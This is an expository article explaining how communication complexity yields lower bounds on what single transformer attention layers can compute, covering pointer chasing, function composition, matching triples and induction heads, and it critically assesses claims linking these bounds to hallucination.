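# Communication complexity limits on transformer attention and chain-of-thought

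## Attention layers and communication problems: the background

The transformer is the neural network design behind almost all large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and attention is its only operation that moves information from one token to another. Attention can carry only a limited number of bits from one place to another, so for a transformer of a given size, there should be questions it cannot answer because they depend on facts from many places in a long prompt. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, studies how many bits people who hold different parts of an input must exchange before one of them can give the answer. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to transformers because it offers a way to prove that such unanswerable questions exist.

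The proofs share a plan, which *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) sets out in a short primer. They show that a small attention layer would let people compute some answer together with little communication, show that the answer can't be computed with so little, and conclude that the layer cannot be small. Before transformers existed, Roughgarden (2015) taught the same plan in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* for streaming algorithms, which read a long run of data once and keep only a small memory. One person runs the algorithm on her half of the data and sends the contents of its memory to a second person, who continues with the other half. If the task requires a long message, the algorithm needs a large memory. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the bottleneck for transformers is the width of the model.

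### What an attention layer computes

Let N be the number of tokens in the input. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its place in the sequence. Call these vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$. (The place has to go into the vector because attention itself ignores order: shuffle the inputs, and the same outputs come out in the shuffled order.) An attention head has three matrices, Q, K and V, whose entries come from training. They turn each vector $x_i$ into a query $Qx_i$, a key $Kx_i$ and a value $Vx_i$. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is a score for how much position j matters to position i. The output at position i is then a weighted average of all the values:

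$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} r_{ij}\,Vx_j, \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Qx_i \cdot Kx_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp(Qx_i \cdot Kx_l)}$$

The fraction on the right is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights at each position sum to 1. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses essentially this formula, adapted from *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023).

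One attention head can look up one item. Suppose that three tokens each contain one fact about somebody's profession and the fourth and last contains the question of what Helen does. If the fact about Helen has a score of 5 and the other three positions have a score of 0, Helen's fact gets a weight of about 0.98 and each of the others gets less than 0.01. The output at the last position is then very nearly the value for Helen's fact, which might encode "doctor".

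A layer runs H heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. Each head outputs a list of d numbers at each position, with p bits per number. Another network then combines the H outputs at each position into a new vector, without access to any other position. Sanford and colleagues treat this per-token network as an arbitrary function, because a large enough network can approximate almost any function. This assumption makes the lower bounds stronger, because anything a layer cannot do with unlimited computation at every position is also impossible with a real network. The assumption also fits the proportions of real models. Their example is the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which takes up to 2,048 tokens of input and has per-token networks of 12,288 dimensions, but a d of only 128.

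So the scarce resource is the exchange between tokens, measured by the layer's width, Hdp. Through one layer, a given position receives from any block of other tokens a vector sum of d numbers per head, at p bits each. With 32 heads, d = 128 and p = 16, this comes to 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes, whether the block holds a hundred tokens or a million.

The formula above lets every token attend to every other, which makes the network an encoder. Most language models that write text are decoders, in which position i attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the sums stop at i. Within a single layer, the two give the same result for the last token of a prompt, since all the other tokens come before it. With more layers, the results can differ, because a decoder computes the vectors for facts at the start of a prompt without using a question at the end. Those vectors therefore have to work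 for any question that might follow.

A transformer is a stack of layers, each working on the vectors that the layer below produced. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, describe a layer as a round of message passing in which all tokens broadcast at once. The depth of the model gives the number of rounds, and the size of the vectors gives the bandwidth. Each query in the first layer depends only on its own token's initial vector. If which token to attend to depends on a fact from elsewhere in the prompt, the lookup has to wait for the second layer, unless the first is wide enough to bring over everything that might be needed.

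There is another way to get more rounds. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next. When the model writes intermediate tokens before its answer, each of them is a chain-of-thought (CoT) step: one more pass through the same layers, over an input that is now one token longer. The query at the new position can depend on what earlier passes found. In the formal model of Peng and colleagues, a single layer that takes R such steps performs R attention operations in succession, each over the whole prompt and all the tokens so far. (Another line of work studies depth and CoT by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, with different tools and often on the strength of unproven conjectures.)

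### Alice, Bob and the price of an answer

In the standard setting, Alice holds one input, Bob holds another, and neither knows what the other has. They want to compute a function of both inputs. They agree beforehand on a protocol, a set of rules for who sends which bits and when. Each turn of sending is a round. Both have unlimited computing power, and only the bits they send are counted. The communication complexity of the function is the number of bits the best protocol sends on its worst input.

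This is never much more than the length of Alice's input, because she can always send all of it, and it is often far less. Roughgarden points out that one bit is enough to decide whether the two inputs together contain an even number of 1s, because Alice can tell Bob whether her own count is even. One working protocol is enough to prove an upper bound, but a lower bound has to rule out every protocol that uses fewer bits, including those that nobody has thought of. For some problems, the argument is surprisingly short.

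One such problem is INDEX. Alice holds a list of n bits and Bob holds a position between 1 and n. Only Alice may send a message, and Bob must then name the bit at his position. Hsu (2023) states in *Representational strengths and limitations of transformers*, a talk on work with Sanford and Telgarsky, that Alice must send at least n bits, the length of the whole list, even though Bob needs only one of them.

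The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. When n = 3, Alice has one of eight lists, from 000 to 111. If she sends two bits, she has only four possible messages, so at least two lists must share a message. For example, 100 and 101 might both lead her to send 10. These lists differ in the third place, so if Bob's position is 3, he gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong for one of them. The same argument works for every n, because there are $2^n$ lists and only $2^{n-1}$ messages of n − 1 bits.

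The problem is hard when Alice speaks first because she does not know which entry Bob needs. If Bob speaks first, he sends the entry's position and she replies with one bit. For a list of a million entries, this takes 21 bits instead of a million.

The entries of a list can also carry more than one bit each. A list of n entries, each chosen from n elements, defines a function from those elements to themselves, and there are $n^n$ such functions. The same count then gives n log n bits (base 2), or just under 10,000 for n = 1,000. The domain size n differs from the number of tokens N, but N is a small multiple of n in a prompt that lists the function fact by fact.

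The number of bits Alice and Bob must exchange for INDEX depends entirely on who may speak. Set disjointness is hard even when both may speak. Alice and Bob each hold n bits, which mark a subset of the same n items, and they must decide whether any item is in both subsets. Roughgarden compares the problem's place in the field to that of satisfiability in the theory of NP-completeness, since it is the standard hard problem used to prove that others are hard. A protocol that never errs needs n bits, even with communication in both directions. If Alice and Bob may toss coins and give a wrong answer up to a third of the time, they still need a number of bits of order n, meaning at least some fixed fraction of n.

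### Pointer chasing and the loss of a round

Pointer chasing lies between these two, because conversation helps only if Alice and Bob exchange enough messages in the right order. Each holds a function from n elements to the same n elements. They start from element 1, apply Alice's function, apply Bob's to the result, then Alice's again, and so on for k lookups. In the obvious protocol, which takes k rounds, Alice announces where the first lookup leads, Bob announces the next element, and they alternate until one of them announces the answer. Each message takes log n bits, so with n = 1,048,576 (2 to the power 20) and four lookups, the total is 80 bits.

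If Bob speaks first and there are still four rounds, he must send his first message without knowing where Alice's first lookup leads. He is in the position of Alice in INDEX, who has a long list and does not know which entry matters. For a chain of two lookups, the problem is INDEX. In longer chains, the later rounds do not make up for the bad start. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a one-page proof that an error-free protocol with the wrong person first needs at least n/8 bits, however long the chain. In the example, that is at least 131,072 bits, compared with 80 when Alice speaks first. A protocol with one round fewer does no better, since it is equivalent to one in which Bob opens with an empty message.

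The proof removes one round at a time. Suppose the protocol uses at most n/8 bits in total. We keep only the functions of Bob's that lead to his most common first message. If that message has t bits, at least a fraction $2^{-t}$ of the functions survive. For some elements, a single value may now have probability 2/n or more, and we fix each such entry at its most likely value. Each fix at least doubles the density of the surviving functions among all functions that agree with the fixed entries. Since a density cannot exceed 1, the fixing stops after at most n/4 entries. Alice's first lookup is still spread thinly over the n elements, so it lands on a fixed entry at most half of the time. We choose a case in which it lands on an unfixed entry. This leaves a chain with one fewer lookup and one fewer round, in which Alice now has to speak too early. After we repeat this until no rounds are left,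 one of the players has to announce an element that could still be almost any of the n.

Christos Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser posed the problem in 1982 and settled the case of two lookups, where one round requires exponentially more communication than two, according to *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025). Papadimitriou also co-wrote the 2024 paper on transformers. Nisan and Wigderson established an exponential gap between k rounds and k − 1 for protocols that may toss coins in *Rounds in Communication Complexity Revisited* (1991).

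If Alice and Bob can flip coins, the penalty for losing a round does shrink as the chain grows. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes a protocol that goes back to Nisan and Wigderson. Alice and Bob pick about 10n/k elements at random and start by telling each other where their functions send those elements. A chain of k lookups will very probably pass through one of them, which lets Alice and Bob skip a round. This takes on the order of (n/k + k) log n bits, and Mao and colleagues prove that any protocol with k − 1 rounds needs at least on the order of n/k + k bits. When k is much smaller than the square root of n, which is a thousand when n is a million, the n/k term dominates and losing a round greatly increases the communication. When k is larger than the square root of n, losing a round hardly matters, because Fischer and colleagues show that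 even with unlimited rounds the communication is of order k log(n/k), close to that of the obvious protocol.

### Representing, learning and doing

The claim that a transformer "cannot" do a task might mean that no setting of the weights computes the right answer on every input, that such a setting exists but training does not find it, or that a particular model, as people use it, gets the answer wrong. Lower bounds address only the first meaning. Hsu gives this caveat near the start of the talk, and Sanford and colleagues call their investigation "purely approximation-theoretic", with a preliminary training experiment in an appendix.

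If a lower bound shows that no weights can solve a task at a given model size, no amount of training data will help. But the existence of suitable weights, such as ones chosen by hand, does not guarantee that training will find them, so a trained model may still fail at a size where good weights exist. A model in use also has many layers, may write out intermediate steps, and mostly receives inputs that are not the worst case. A protocol that fails in the worst case can still do well on most inputs. In the three-bit example, Alice could send the first two entries of her list and leave Bob to guess the third. She would be sending fewer bits than the lower bound requires, but Bob would still be right five times out of six on random inputs.

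Hsu counts a task as easy for transformers if the model size it requires grows more slowly than any fixed power of N, as log N does, and as hard if it grows at least as fast as some fixed power, such as the square root. This is a sensible way to sort tasks, but it does not give the prompt length at which a hard task becomes impossible for a given model. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers cannot recognise whether, for instance, a phrase contains an even number of negations. Peng and colleagues say this limit appears to hold only for unrealistically long inputs, and that other researchers have since presented transformers that do the task reliably at any practical length.

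Bounds from communication complexity can also err in the opposite direction, by overestimating what an attention layer can do. They allow Alice to encode her list in any way, whereas an attention head can only pass on weighted sums, so a layer with enough bits to satisfy the bound may still be unable to use them. Peng and colleagues say the bounds often overestimate vastly, and they consider this a greater weakness than the bounds being asymptotic.

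## Proof that one attention layer cannot compose two large functions

Peng and colleagues chose function composition because they wanted an impossible task that was close to what people ask of language models. The prompt contains a list of facts defining a function g ("the mother of John is Helen", "the mother of Charlotte is Eve"), then a list defining a function f ("Helen is a doctor", "Jane is a teacher"), and ends with a query such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" If x is John, the right answer is f(g(x)). Composition is also needed when the prompt contains the facts that Alan Turing was born in London and that London is in the UK, and the query is which country he was born in. Grammar can require it too, since a reader may have to trace the word "it" to "this deficiency" and then trace that phrase to an earlier sentence.

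Suppose f and g each map n elements to n elements, so the prompt lists 2n facts. The theorem concerns a single layer with H heads, each of which outputs d numbers of p bits. If H(d+1)p is less than n log n, the layer gets at least one prompt wrong. If f and g are also random, it is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log n), where R is the shortfall in bits, n log n − H(d+1)p.

### Faye, Grace and Xavier

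The proof needs three people instead of Alice and Bob. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier one message, but they may not talk to each other, and Xavier may not reply. He must then compute f(g(x)). Grace's message can be any length, and only the bits Faye sends count toward the total communication.

Grace can send just g(x), say "Helen", because Xavier has no use for the rest of g. He then needs one entry of f, but Faye has to write her message without knowing which one. This is INDEX again, with Faye in Alice's place and a list of elements instead of bits. By the same pigeonhole argument, if Faye sends fewer than n log n bits, at least two functions share a message. These two functions differ at some element z, so if g(x) = z, Xavier will be wrong for one of them.

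The pigeonhole argument shows only that some bad prompt exists, and such prompts might be rare. To bound the error rate on random prompts, Peng and colleagues use information theory. Suppose Faye's message has n log n − R bits, so it carries at most that much information about f. Because the entries of a random function are independent, the information the message carries about each entry adds up to at most this total, which averages to at most log n − R/n bits per entry. Since g(x) is random and independent of Faye's message, this average also applies to the entry Xavier needs. He would need log n bits to be sure of that entry, so on average he is short by at least R/n bits.

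Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns missing information into errors. If Xavier is wrong with probability δ, then

$$h(\delta) + \delta \log n \;\ge\; \frac{R}{n}$$

where h(δ) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The left side is the most uncertainty that somebody with an error rate of δ can still have: at most one bit about whether his guess is right, plus log n bits about the true answer in the cases where it is wrong. Peng and colleagues derive the simpler bound δ ≥ R/(3n log n) from this.

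### From a layer to a protocol

Now suppose that some attention layer composes functions correctly. Faye, Grace and Xavier can use it to play their game. Faye writes the part of the prompt that lists f, Grace writes the part that lists g, and Xavier writes the query. Xavier must then compute the layer's output at the token t where the answer should appear.

Each token's initial vector depends only on the token and its place, so all three can compute the vectors for their own part of the prompt. The output of a head at position t is a weighted average over all the tokens, and a weighted average is one sum divided by another. Both sums split into three parts:

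$$y_t = \frac{F + G + X}{F' + G' + X'}, \qquad F = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{Faye's part}} e^{Qx_t \cdot Kx_j}\, Vx_j, \qquad F' = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{Faye's part}} e^{Qx_t \cdot Kx_j}$$

G and G′ are the same sums over Grace's tokens, and X and X′ are the same sums over Xavier's. Similarly, one could compute the average income across three countries if each reported only its total income and population.

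Faye therefore sends F, a list of d numbers, and F′, a single number. At p bits per number, she sends (d+1)p bits for each head and H(d+1)p bits in all. (The extra 1, compared with the width Hdp, is for the denominator.) Grace sends her sums too. Xavier adds everything up, divides, and applies the network that combines the heads. He now has the layer's output, which by assumption is f(g(x)). But if H(d+1)p is less than n log n, Faye has sent too few bits for this to work on every prompt, so no such layer exists. The lower bound on the protocol's error rate also applies to the layer, because a layer that was wrong less often would give Xavier a protocol with a lower error rate than is possible.

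The weights in F and F′ depend on the vector at position t, which may contain x, so Peng and colleagues let Faye and Grace know x from the start. Knowing x does not help Faye, because she still does not know g(x). In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) start from the same ratio of sums to derive a different kind of limit, on the number of heads alone.

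The count of p bits per sum is slightly too low. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, point out that the exponentials can overflow a p-bit number even when the scores do not. In their protocol, the parties first agree on the largest score and subtract it from every score, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. The protocol uses 3m(p + log N)H bits, where m is the width of their model. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, have the sender report her weighted average and the logarithm of her denominator, and show that rounding each to 3p bits is accurate enough. A careful version of the theorem would therefore have a constant of about 3 in front of H(d+1)p, which changes the threshold but not how it grows.

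### What the bound comes to in numbers

The paper is inconsistent about what d means, which matters for putting numbers into the theorem. The theorem calls d the embedding dimension, which is the length of each token's vector, but the paper's definitions use D for that and d for the length of a head's output. The proof uses the second meaning, because Faye sends a sum of the values $Vx_j$, which have the length of a head's output.

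A layer with H = 12, d = 64 and p = 16 can carry 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits from Faye's part of the prompt. A random function has n log n bits, which exceeds this limit once n passes about 1,220. With the careful count of three times as many bits, the threshold is near n = 3,200. In the usual design, the heads divide the embedding among them, so D would be 12 × 64 = 768. Using D in place of d in the first calculation would put the threshold near n = 11,000, nine times higher than 1,220.

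At n = 1,220, the prompt lists 2,440 facts, or roughly 16,000 tokens if each fact takes six or seven. For the previous section's wider layer, which has 32 heads and d = 128, the threshold is near n = 5,300. Peng and colleagues say their limit applies once the domain is larger than the dimension parameters, which they say are typically in the hundreds. That summary is loose, because n log n has to exceed the whole product H(d+1)p.

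The table gives error rates on random queries for the layer with 12 heads, using the paper's own count of 12,480 bits.

| n | Bits in a random f | Lower bound in the theorem | Lower bound from Fano's inequality directly | Error rate if Faye lists what fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,220 | 12,508 | 0.08% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 21,932 | 14% | 35% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 61,439 | 27% | 73% | 80% |
| 20,000 | 285,754 | 32% | 93% | 96% |

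Just past the threshold, the guaranteed error rate is less than one in a thousand. At n = 2,000 it is 14%, and it can never exceed a third because of the 3 in the formula. Solving Fano's inequality for δ without the simplification gives much higher rates. The last column gives the error rate of a scheme that Peng and colleagues describe to show that their bound is close to the best possible. In this scheme, Faye sends as many entries of f as she can fit. For n = 2,000, she has room for 1,138 entries, and Xavier is wrong on nearly all the others. So at n = 2,000, the best possible encoding in 12,480 bits would fail on between 35% and 43% of random queries. A real attention head presumably does worse, because it can only send weighted sums.

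These rates hold for random functions, and the facts in an ordinary prompt are rarely so varied. If everyone on the list is a doctor, Faye needs almost no bits. Peng and colleagues say that for other distributions, the entropy of f replaces n log n. If 2,000 people each have one of 16 equally common professions, the entropy of f is only 4 bits per person, or 8,000 bits in total. The layer in the example can carry more than that, so the theorem implies nothing about it until the list reaches 3,120 people.

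The precision p also matters, since a single number with enough digits could hold all of f. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) note in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* that the argument works only if p grows more slowly than the input length. They use a different method to prove that a small single layer still fails with infinite precision.

### Is it composition that fails, or lookup?

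Grace's messages don't count toward the communication limit in this proof, so she can simply tell Xavier g(x), and the only difficulty is getting one entry of f from Faye. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that one can argue the task they proved impossible is evaluating a single function. Their example is a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and ends with "where was Einstein born?" If the answer has to appear at the last token, the same proof shows that one layer cannot give it reliably once the list is long enough.

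The last token in the prompt is the question mark. In a single layer, its query vector depends only on that token and its position, so it gives the birthplace facts the same scores whether the question is about Einstein or Marie Curie. Looking up one item is what an attention head does best, but here the head can't use the name in the question to choose which birthplace to look up. Faye can compute F and F′ without knowing that name. Her H(d+1)p bits must therefore be enough to answer for every name on the list, which takes n log n bits.

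Now suppose the prompt ends with the name itself and the answer has to appear there. The query vector can depend on "Einstein", so Faye needs the name to compute her sums. But once she knows the name, she could just send Einstein's birthplace, which takes only log n bits, so the contradiction disappears.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a small layer is enough in this case. In their version of the task, the prompt is a list of N symbols followed by a number, and the layer has to output the symbol at that position. They give each position a vector of about log N numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two different vectors is at most 1/4 and that of a vector with itself is at least 3/4. The query at the last token is the vector for the position it names, multiplied by a factor η, so the correct symbol scores at least 3η/4 and every other symbol scores at most η/4. For N = 1,000,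 an η of just over 16 is enough to put three quarters of the attention on the correct symbol.

So the position where the answer has to appear matters a great deal, and Peng and colleagues changed it between versions of their paper. In the February 2024 version, the answer appears at the token "John". From that position, a small layer can find John's mother, at least if each fact occupies a single token, but it cannot find her profession, because no query can depend on "Helen" until the layer has finished. The theorem in this version is therefore about composition. In the version published at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling, the answer appears at the question mark or at an end-of-text token. From there, a small layer cannot even find John's mother if the list is long enough, so its failure to find her profession does not show that composition is especially difficult.

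A second layer removes this limit. In "where was Einstein born?", the name is two places before the question mark, so in the first layer the question mark can attend to the name and copy it into its own vector. In the second layer, the question mark's query depends on "Einstein", and the lookup succeeds. Composition works similarly when the prompt ends with "John". The first layer fetches "Helen", and the second uses "Helen" to fetch "doctor". Kozachinskiy and colleagues also say that a two-layer transformer can solve the function composition task. If the prompt ends with a question mark instead, one more lookup is needed, and a third layer is a simple way to provide it.

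In ordinary text, a fact such as "Helen is a doctor" takes up several tokens, and the initial vector for "doctor" contains nothing about Helen. One layer has to combine the two before a later layer can find the fact by the name "Helen". Sanford and colleagues report that two layers are enough for this kind of basic lookup, with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and a precision of order log N.

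The proof does not extend to a second layer. After the first layer, the vectors at Faye's tokens may already depend on Grace's and Xavier's parts of the prompt, so Faye can no longer compute her sums alone. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that there is no way to convert two-layer transformers into two-party protocols that use equally little communication. They construct small two-layer transformers that solve set disjointness, and such a conversion would let Alice and Bob solve that problem with far fewer bits than it requires.

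### The link to hallucination

Peng and colleagues hope the theorem will help explain "the root causes of hallucinations in large language models", the question that opens their abstract. A hallucination is an answer that conflicts with the prompt or with the training data. In their first example, taken from another paper on hallucinations, a model gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father even though its prompt contained the father's name and date of birth. The model failed at composition, but the theorem can't explain the failure because the prompt contained only two relevant facts, and the theorem applies only to prompts with well over a thousand.

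The paper's other examples are also too small for the theorem to apply. One is the genealogy at the start of Matthew's gospel, written as 41 sentences of the form "Abraham was the father of Isaac" and followed by a question about Isaac's grandchildren. A random function on 41 elements contains about 220 bits, and the layer with 12 heads can carry more than fifty times as many. If a model with dozens of layers gets this question wrong, the cause must be something other than the theorem's limit, such as what the model learned in training or how poorly weighted sums encode a list.

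The theorem also doesn't apply to hallucinations about facts from the training data. The proof assumes that f is given in the prompt, where it could be any of $n^n$ functions. If the model learned each person's profession in training, f is fixed, and the network that processes each token can store it. One head can then retrieve "Helen" from the prompt and the network can map "Helen" to "doctor", so a single layer composes the two functions.

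Peng and colleagues acknowledge most of the gap between their theorem and their broader claim. They say the result covers one layer, the error probability is above zero but below one, and the domain has to be large. They call complexity results of this kind "mere warnings". They only "suspect" that models with many layers have the same weakness, and their result for several layers rests on unproven conjectures. For smaller domains, they offer what they call anecdotal evidence from prompting chatbots. They also expect a short chain of thought to get around the limit for a single composition; their theorem on CoT steps is about long chains of functions. In support of the broader claim, they argue that hard computational problems often become difficult at quite modest sizes, but they concede that the opposite is also common, since people routinely solve very large instances of some NP-complete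 problems.

The paper also discusses sources of hallucination unrelated to layer width. A language model must always produce a next token, even when no candidate is clearly the best, for instance because the prompt is ambiguous. It may then pick a wrong one, and later tokens build on the mistake. This seems a more natural explanation for many everyday hallucinations than the theorem.

Retellings tend to omit the conditions. *Beyond the Black Box* mentions that the domains must be large, but says the limitation "has been linked to the emergence of hallucinations" without saying how strong the link is. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) introduces recent results on compositional tasks as "suggesting a hard limit" to what large language models can do. A hard limit does exist for a single layer and a long enough list, but all chatbots have more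 than one layer.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that noise building up in the attention mechanism explains the errors better than limited expressive power does, since modern models write out a chain of thought, which increases what they can express. In its test, three language models had to compute $C_{i+1} = A_i C_i + B_i$ repeatedly, with $A_i$ and $B_i$ taken from two lists of small whole numbers. As the lists grew longer, accuracy fell in line with a formula based on this noise. A good fit does not establish the cause, and repeated arithmetic is a different task from finding one fact among thousands. But noise could at least produce errors on short prompts, where the theorem allows a perfect score.

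## Other one-layer proofs: matching triples, copying patterns and averaging

Researchers had proved another task too hard for a small attention layer before they turned to function composition. According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky was the first to derive such bounds from communication complexity. Its hard task is arithmetic, and later proofs deal with copying patterns and matching brackets. All of these proofs turn a layer into a protocol using the partial sums that Faye sent to Xavier, but they divide the input between Alice and Bob differently. This division largely determines which networks a proof applies to.

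### Pairs and triples that sum to zero

In Match2, the input is a sequence of N whole numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, with a fixed modulus M. At each position i, the layer must output 1 if $x_i + x_j$ is a multiple of M for some $x_j$ in the sequence, and 0 otherwise. In Match3, it must output 1 if $x_i + x_j + x_k$ is a multiple of M for some two other numbers $x_j$ and $x_k$ in the sequence, and 0 otherwise.

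One head with d = 3 solves Match2, however long the sequence. The head treats each number as a direction on a clock face with M hours, at the angle $\theta_i = 2\pi x_i / M$. The query at position i and the key at position j are

$$c\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i,\ 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\cos\theta_j,\ -\sin\theta_j,\ 0)$$

and their dot product is $c \cos(\theta_i + \theta_j)$. This reaches its maximum, c, exactly when the two angles add up to a whole number of turns. If M = 12, the numbers 5 and 7 get a score of c, while 5 and 8 get only 0.87c.

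Softmax weights always sum to 1, so the head also needs a token to attend to when there is no match. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky append a blank token with value 0 and key (0, 0, 1), which scores c with every query. All other tokens have value 1. If c is large enough, numbers that don't match get almost no weight. Without a match, the blank token gets nearly all the weight and the output is at most 1/6. With one match, the blank token and the match share the weight and the output is close to 1/2. The per-token network then only has to distinguish these cases.

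Match3 is different. A single layer that computes it needs a width Hdp of at least order N/log log N. (The divisor hardly matters, since log log N is below 5 for any input of fewer than four billion tokens.)

The proof uses set disjointness. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a subset of n items. They write a sequence of 2n + 1 numbers, starting with 0, followed by n numbers from Alice and n from Bob. For item i, Alice writes i + 1 if she has it, and Bob writes M − (i + 1) if he has it. Each writes 1 for an item they don't have. For example, take n = 3 and M = 10, and let Alice have items 1 and 3 and Bob have items 2 and 3. The sequence is then 0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 7, 6. The 0 belongs to a matching triple, since 0 + 4 + 6 = 10, but only because Alice and Bob both have item 3. If Bob didn't have it, his last number would be 1 and the 0 would not belong to any matching triple.

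So the layer's output at the first position reveals whether the two sets overlap. Both parties know that the first number is 0, which lets each of them compute the sums over their own half. They exchange on the order of Hdp log log N bits, and disjointness requires n. (The proof needs the three positions in a triple to be distinct. The paper's definition doesn't say so, and without that condition 0 + 0 + 0 would always count as a match.)

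But with a 0 in first position, the triple is really a pair. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky remark that two layers with one head each and a constant d can handle all the inputs in this proof: the first layer runs Match2 at every position, and the second checks whether there was a match at any of them. The proof shows that one small layer cannot detect a match between two tokens and report it at a third. As with the theorem on function composition, this limit is a little more basic than the theorem's name suggests.

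Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky conjecture that matching three arbitrary numbers is hard for deeper networks, in the sense that the depth, the number of heads, d or p would have to grow as a power of N. Their heuristic argument is that after L layers, a position can have information about at most HdpL of the inputs. If one triple is hidden among random numbers, it is unlikely that any position has information about two of its three members unless HdpL is at least of order $\sqrt{N}$. The argument assumes that the information a position gathers is independent of where the triple is, and a proof would have to do without that assumption.

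They also doubt that language often calls for the full task. A model that links a subject, a verb and an object has hints to go on, such as that the three words are usually close together. Two easier versions of Match3 include hints of this kind:

- If two of the three numbers must be neighbours, two layers with one head each and d = 3 are enough. The first layer adds each number to its neighbour, and the second runs Match2 on the sums.
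- If all three must lie within K positions of one another, one layer is enough, with d of order K log N. Each position collects the numbers around it, and its per-token network checks them for triples.

### Averaging over a few chosen positions

The collecting step in the second version is a case of what the 2023 paper calls sparse averaging. Each token contains a vector and a list of q positions, and the output at that token must be the average of the vectors at those positions. With q = 1, the task is to look up the vector at a given position.

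One head can compute this average to any chosen accuracy if d is of order q log N, plus the length of the vectors to be averaged. Each position gets a key made of random signs. For any q positions, there is then a query whose dot product is 1 with each of their keys and at most 1/2 with every other key. If these dot products are multiplied by a large enough factor, the softmax gives each of the q positions a weight close to 1/q and the rest a total weight close to 0.

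The factor of q is unavoidable. This time Alice holds the list and Bob holds the vectors, which are single numbers here. Each of q items has two positions. Bob puts +1 at the first if he has the item and −1 if he doesn't, and he always puts −1 at the second. Alice lists the first position for every item she has and the second for every item she lacks. The average is −1 if their sets are disjoint, and each shared item raises it by 2/q. Alice can send Bob her query in on the order of dp bits, and he can then compute the average, so dp must be at least of order q. This bound does not depend on the length of the sequence.

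Sequence length matters a great deal for other kinds of network, even when q = 1. A recurrent network reads the tokens one at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, so Roughgarden's argument about streaming algorithms applies to it. If Alice holds the data and Bob holds the later tokens that refer to them, the memory must have at least (N − 1)/2 bits. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky note that INDEX would give a simpler proof, but they reduce from disjointness because that also covers networks that read the sequence several times. Each extra reading lets Alice and Bob exchange another pair of messages, and disjointness stays hard even when both can send messages.

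A fully connected feedforward network takes in all N tokens as one long list of numbers. Its first layer needs at least N/2 units if each token contains one number to be averaged, and proportionally more if each contains several. The proof uses linear algebra, not communication complexity. If the first layer has fewer units, some change to the data leaves every unit unaffected, so the network gives the same answer for two inputs that require different answers. The bound holds at any precision.

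The comparison with recurrent networks depends on whether one counts parameters or memory. A running transformer keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory also grows with N. Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may look unfair, but reply that researchers usually compare language models with equal numbers of parameters. That is a reasonable way to choose between architectures, though it means that attention's advantage here comes from memory that grows with the prompt, not from storing the data more compactly.

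### Copying what came next

Researchers have found many heads in trained language models that continue repeated patterns, which they call induction heads. The corresponding task is to find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. For example, if the current word is "Mrs" and it last appeared in "Mrs Dalloway", the output is "Dalloway".

In their 2024 note, Sanford and colleagues prove that a single layer needs a width of order N for this task, even if the input contains only the symbols 0, 1 and "?". They reduce from INDEX, with Alice's and Bob's symbols alternating. Suppose Alice has the bits 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third. In front of each of Alice's bits, Bob inserts a symbol of his own, which is "?" before the third bit and 0 before the others. A final "?" completes the sequence:

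0 **1** 0 **0** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

Alice's bits are in bold. The earlier "?" comes directly before her third bit, so the correct output at the end is that bit. Both parties know that the last symbol is "?", so Alice can compute her partial sums without knowing where Bob put the earlier "?". Her message must be at least as long as her list, which takes up nearly half of the sequence.

Unlike the question mark at the end of the birthplace prompt, the last token here contains the information the head needs, and one head could easily find the earlier "?". But the symbol to output comes right after that "?", and its initial vector contains nothing about the token before it. With two layers, the first can copy each token into the vector of the next token, and the second can attend to a position whose copied token matches the current one. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per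 layer is enough for this, without any per-token networks. Two layers need a width of only order log N, so the gap between one layer and two is exponential.

The note doesn't give the sequence length at which the bound takes effect. At 3p bits per number, the previous section's 12-head layer can pass on 3 × 12,480 = 37,440 bits, so it must fail on a list of single bits once the sequence exceeds about 75,000 tokens. If Alice's entries instead come from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each carries almost 16 bits, and by the same proof the threshold is about 4,800 tokens.

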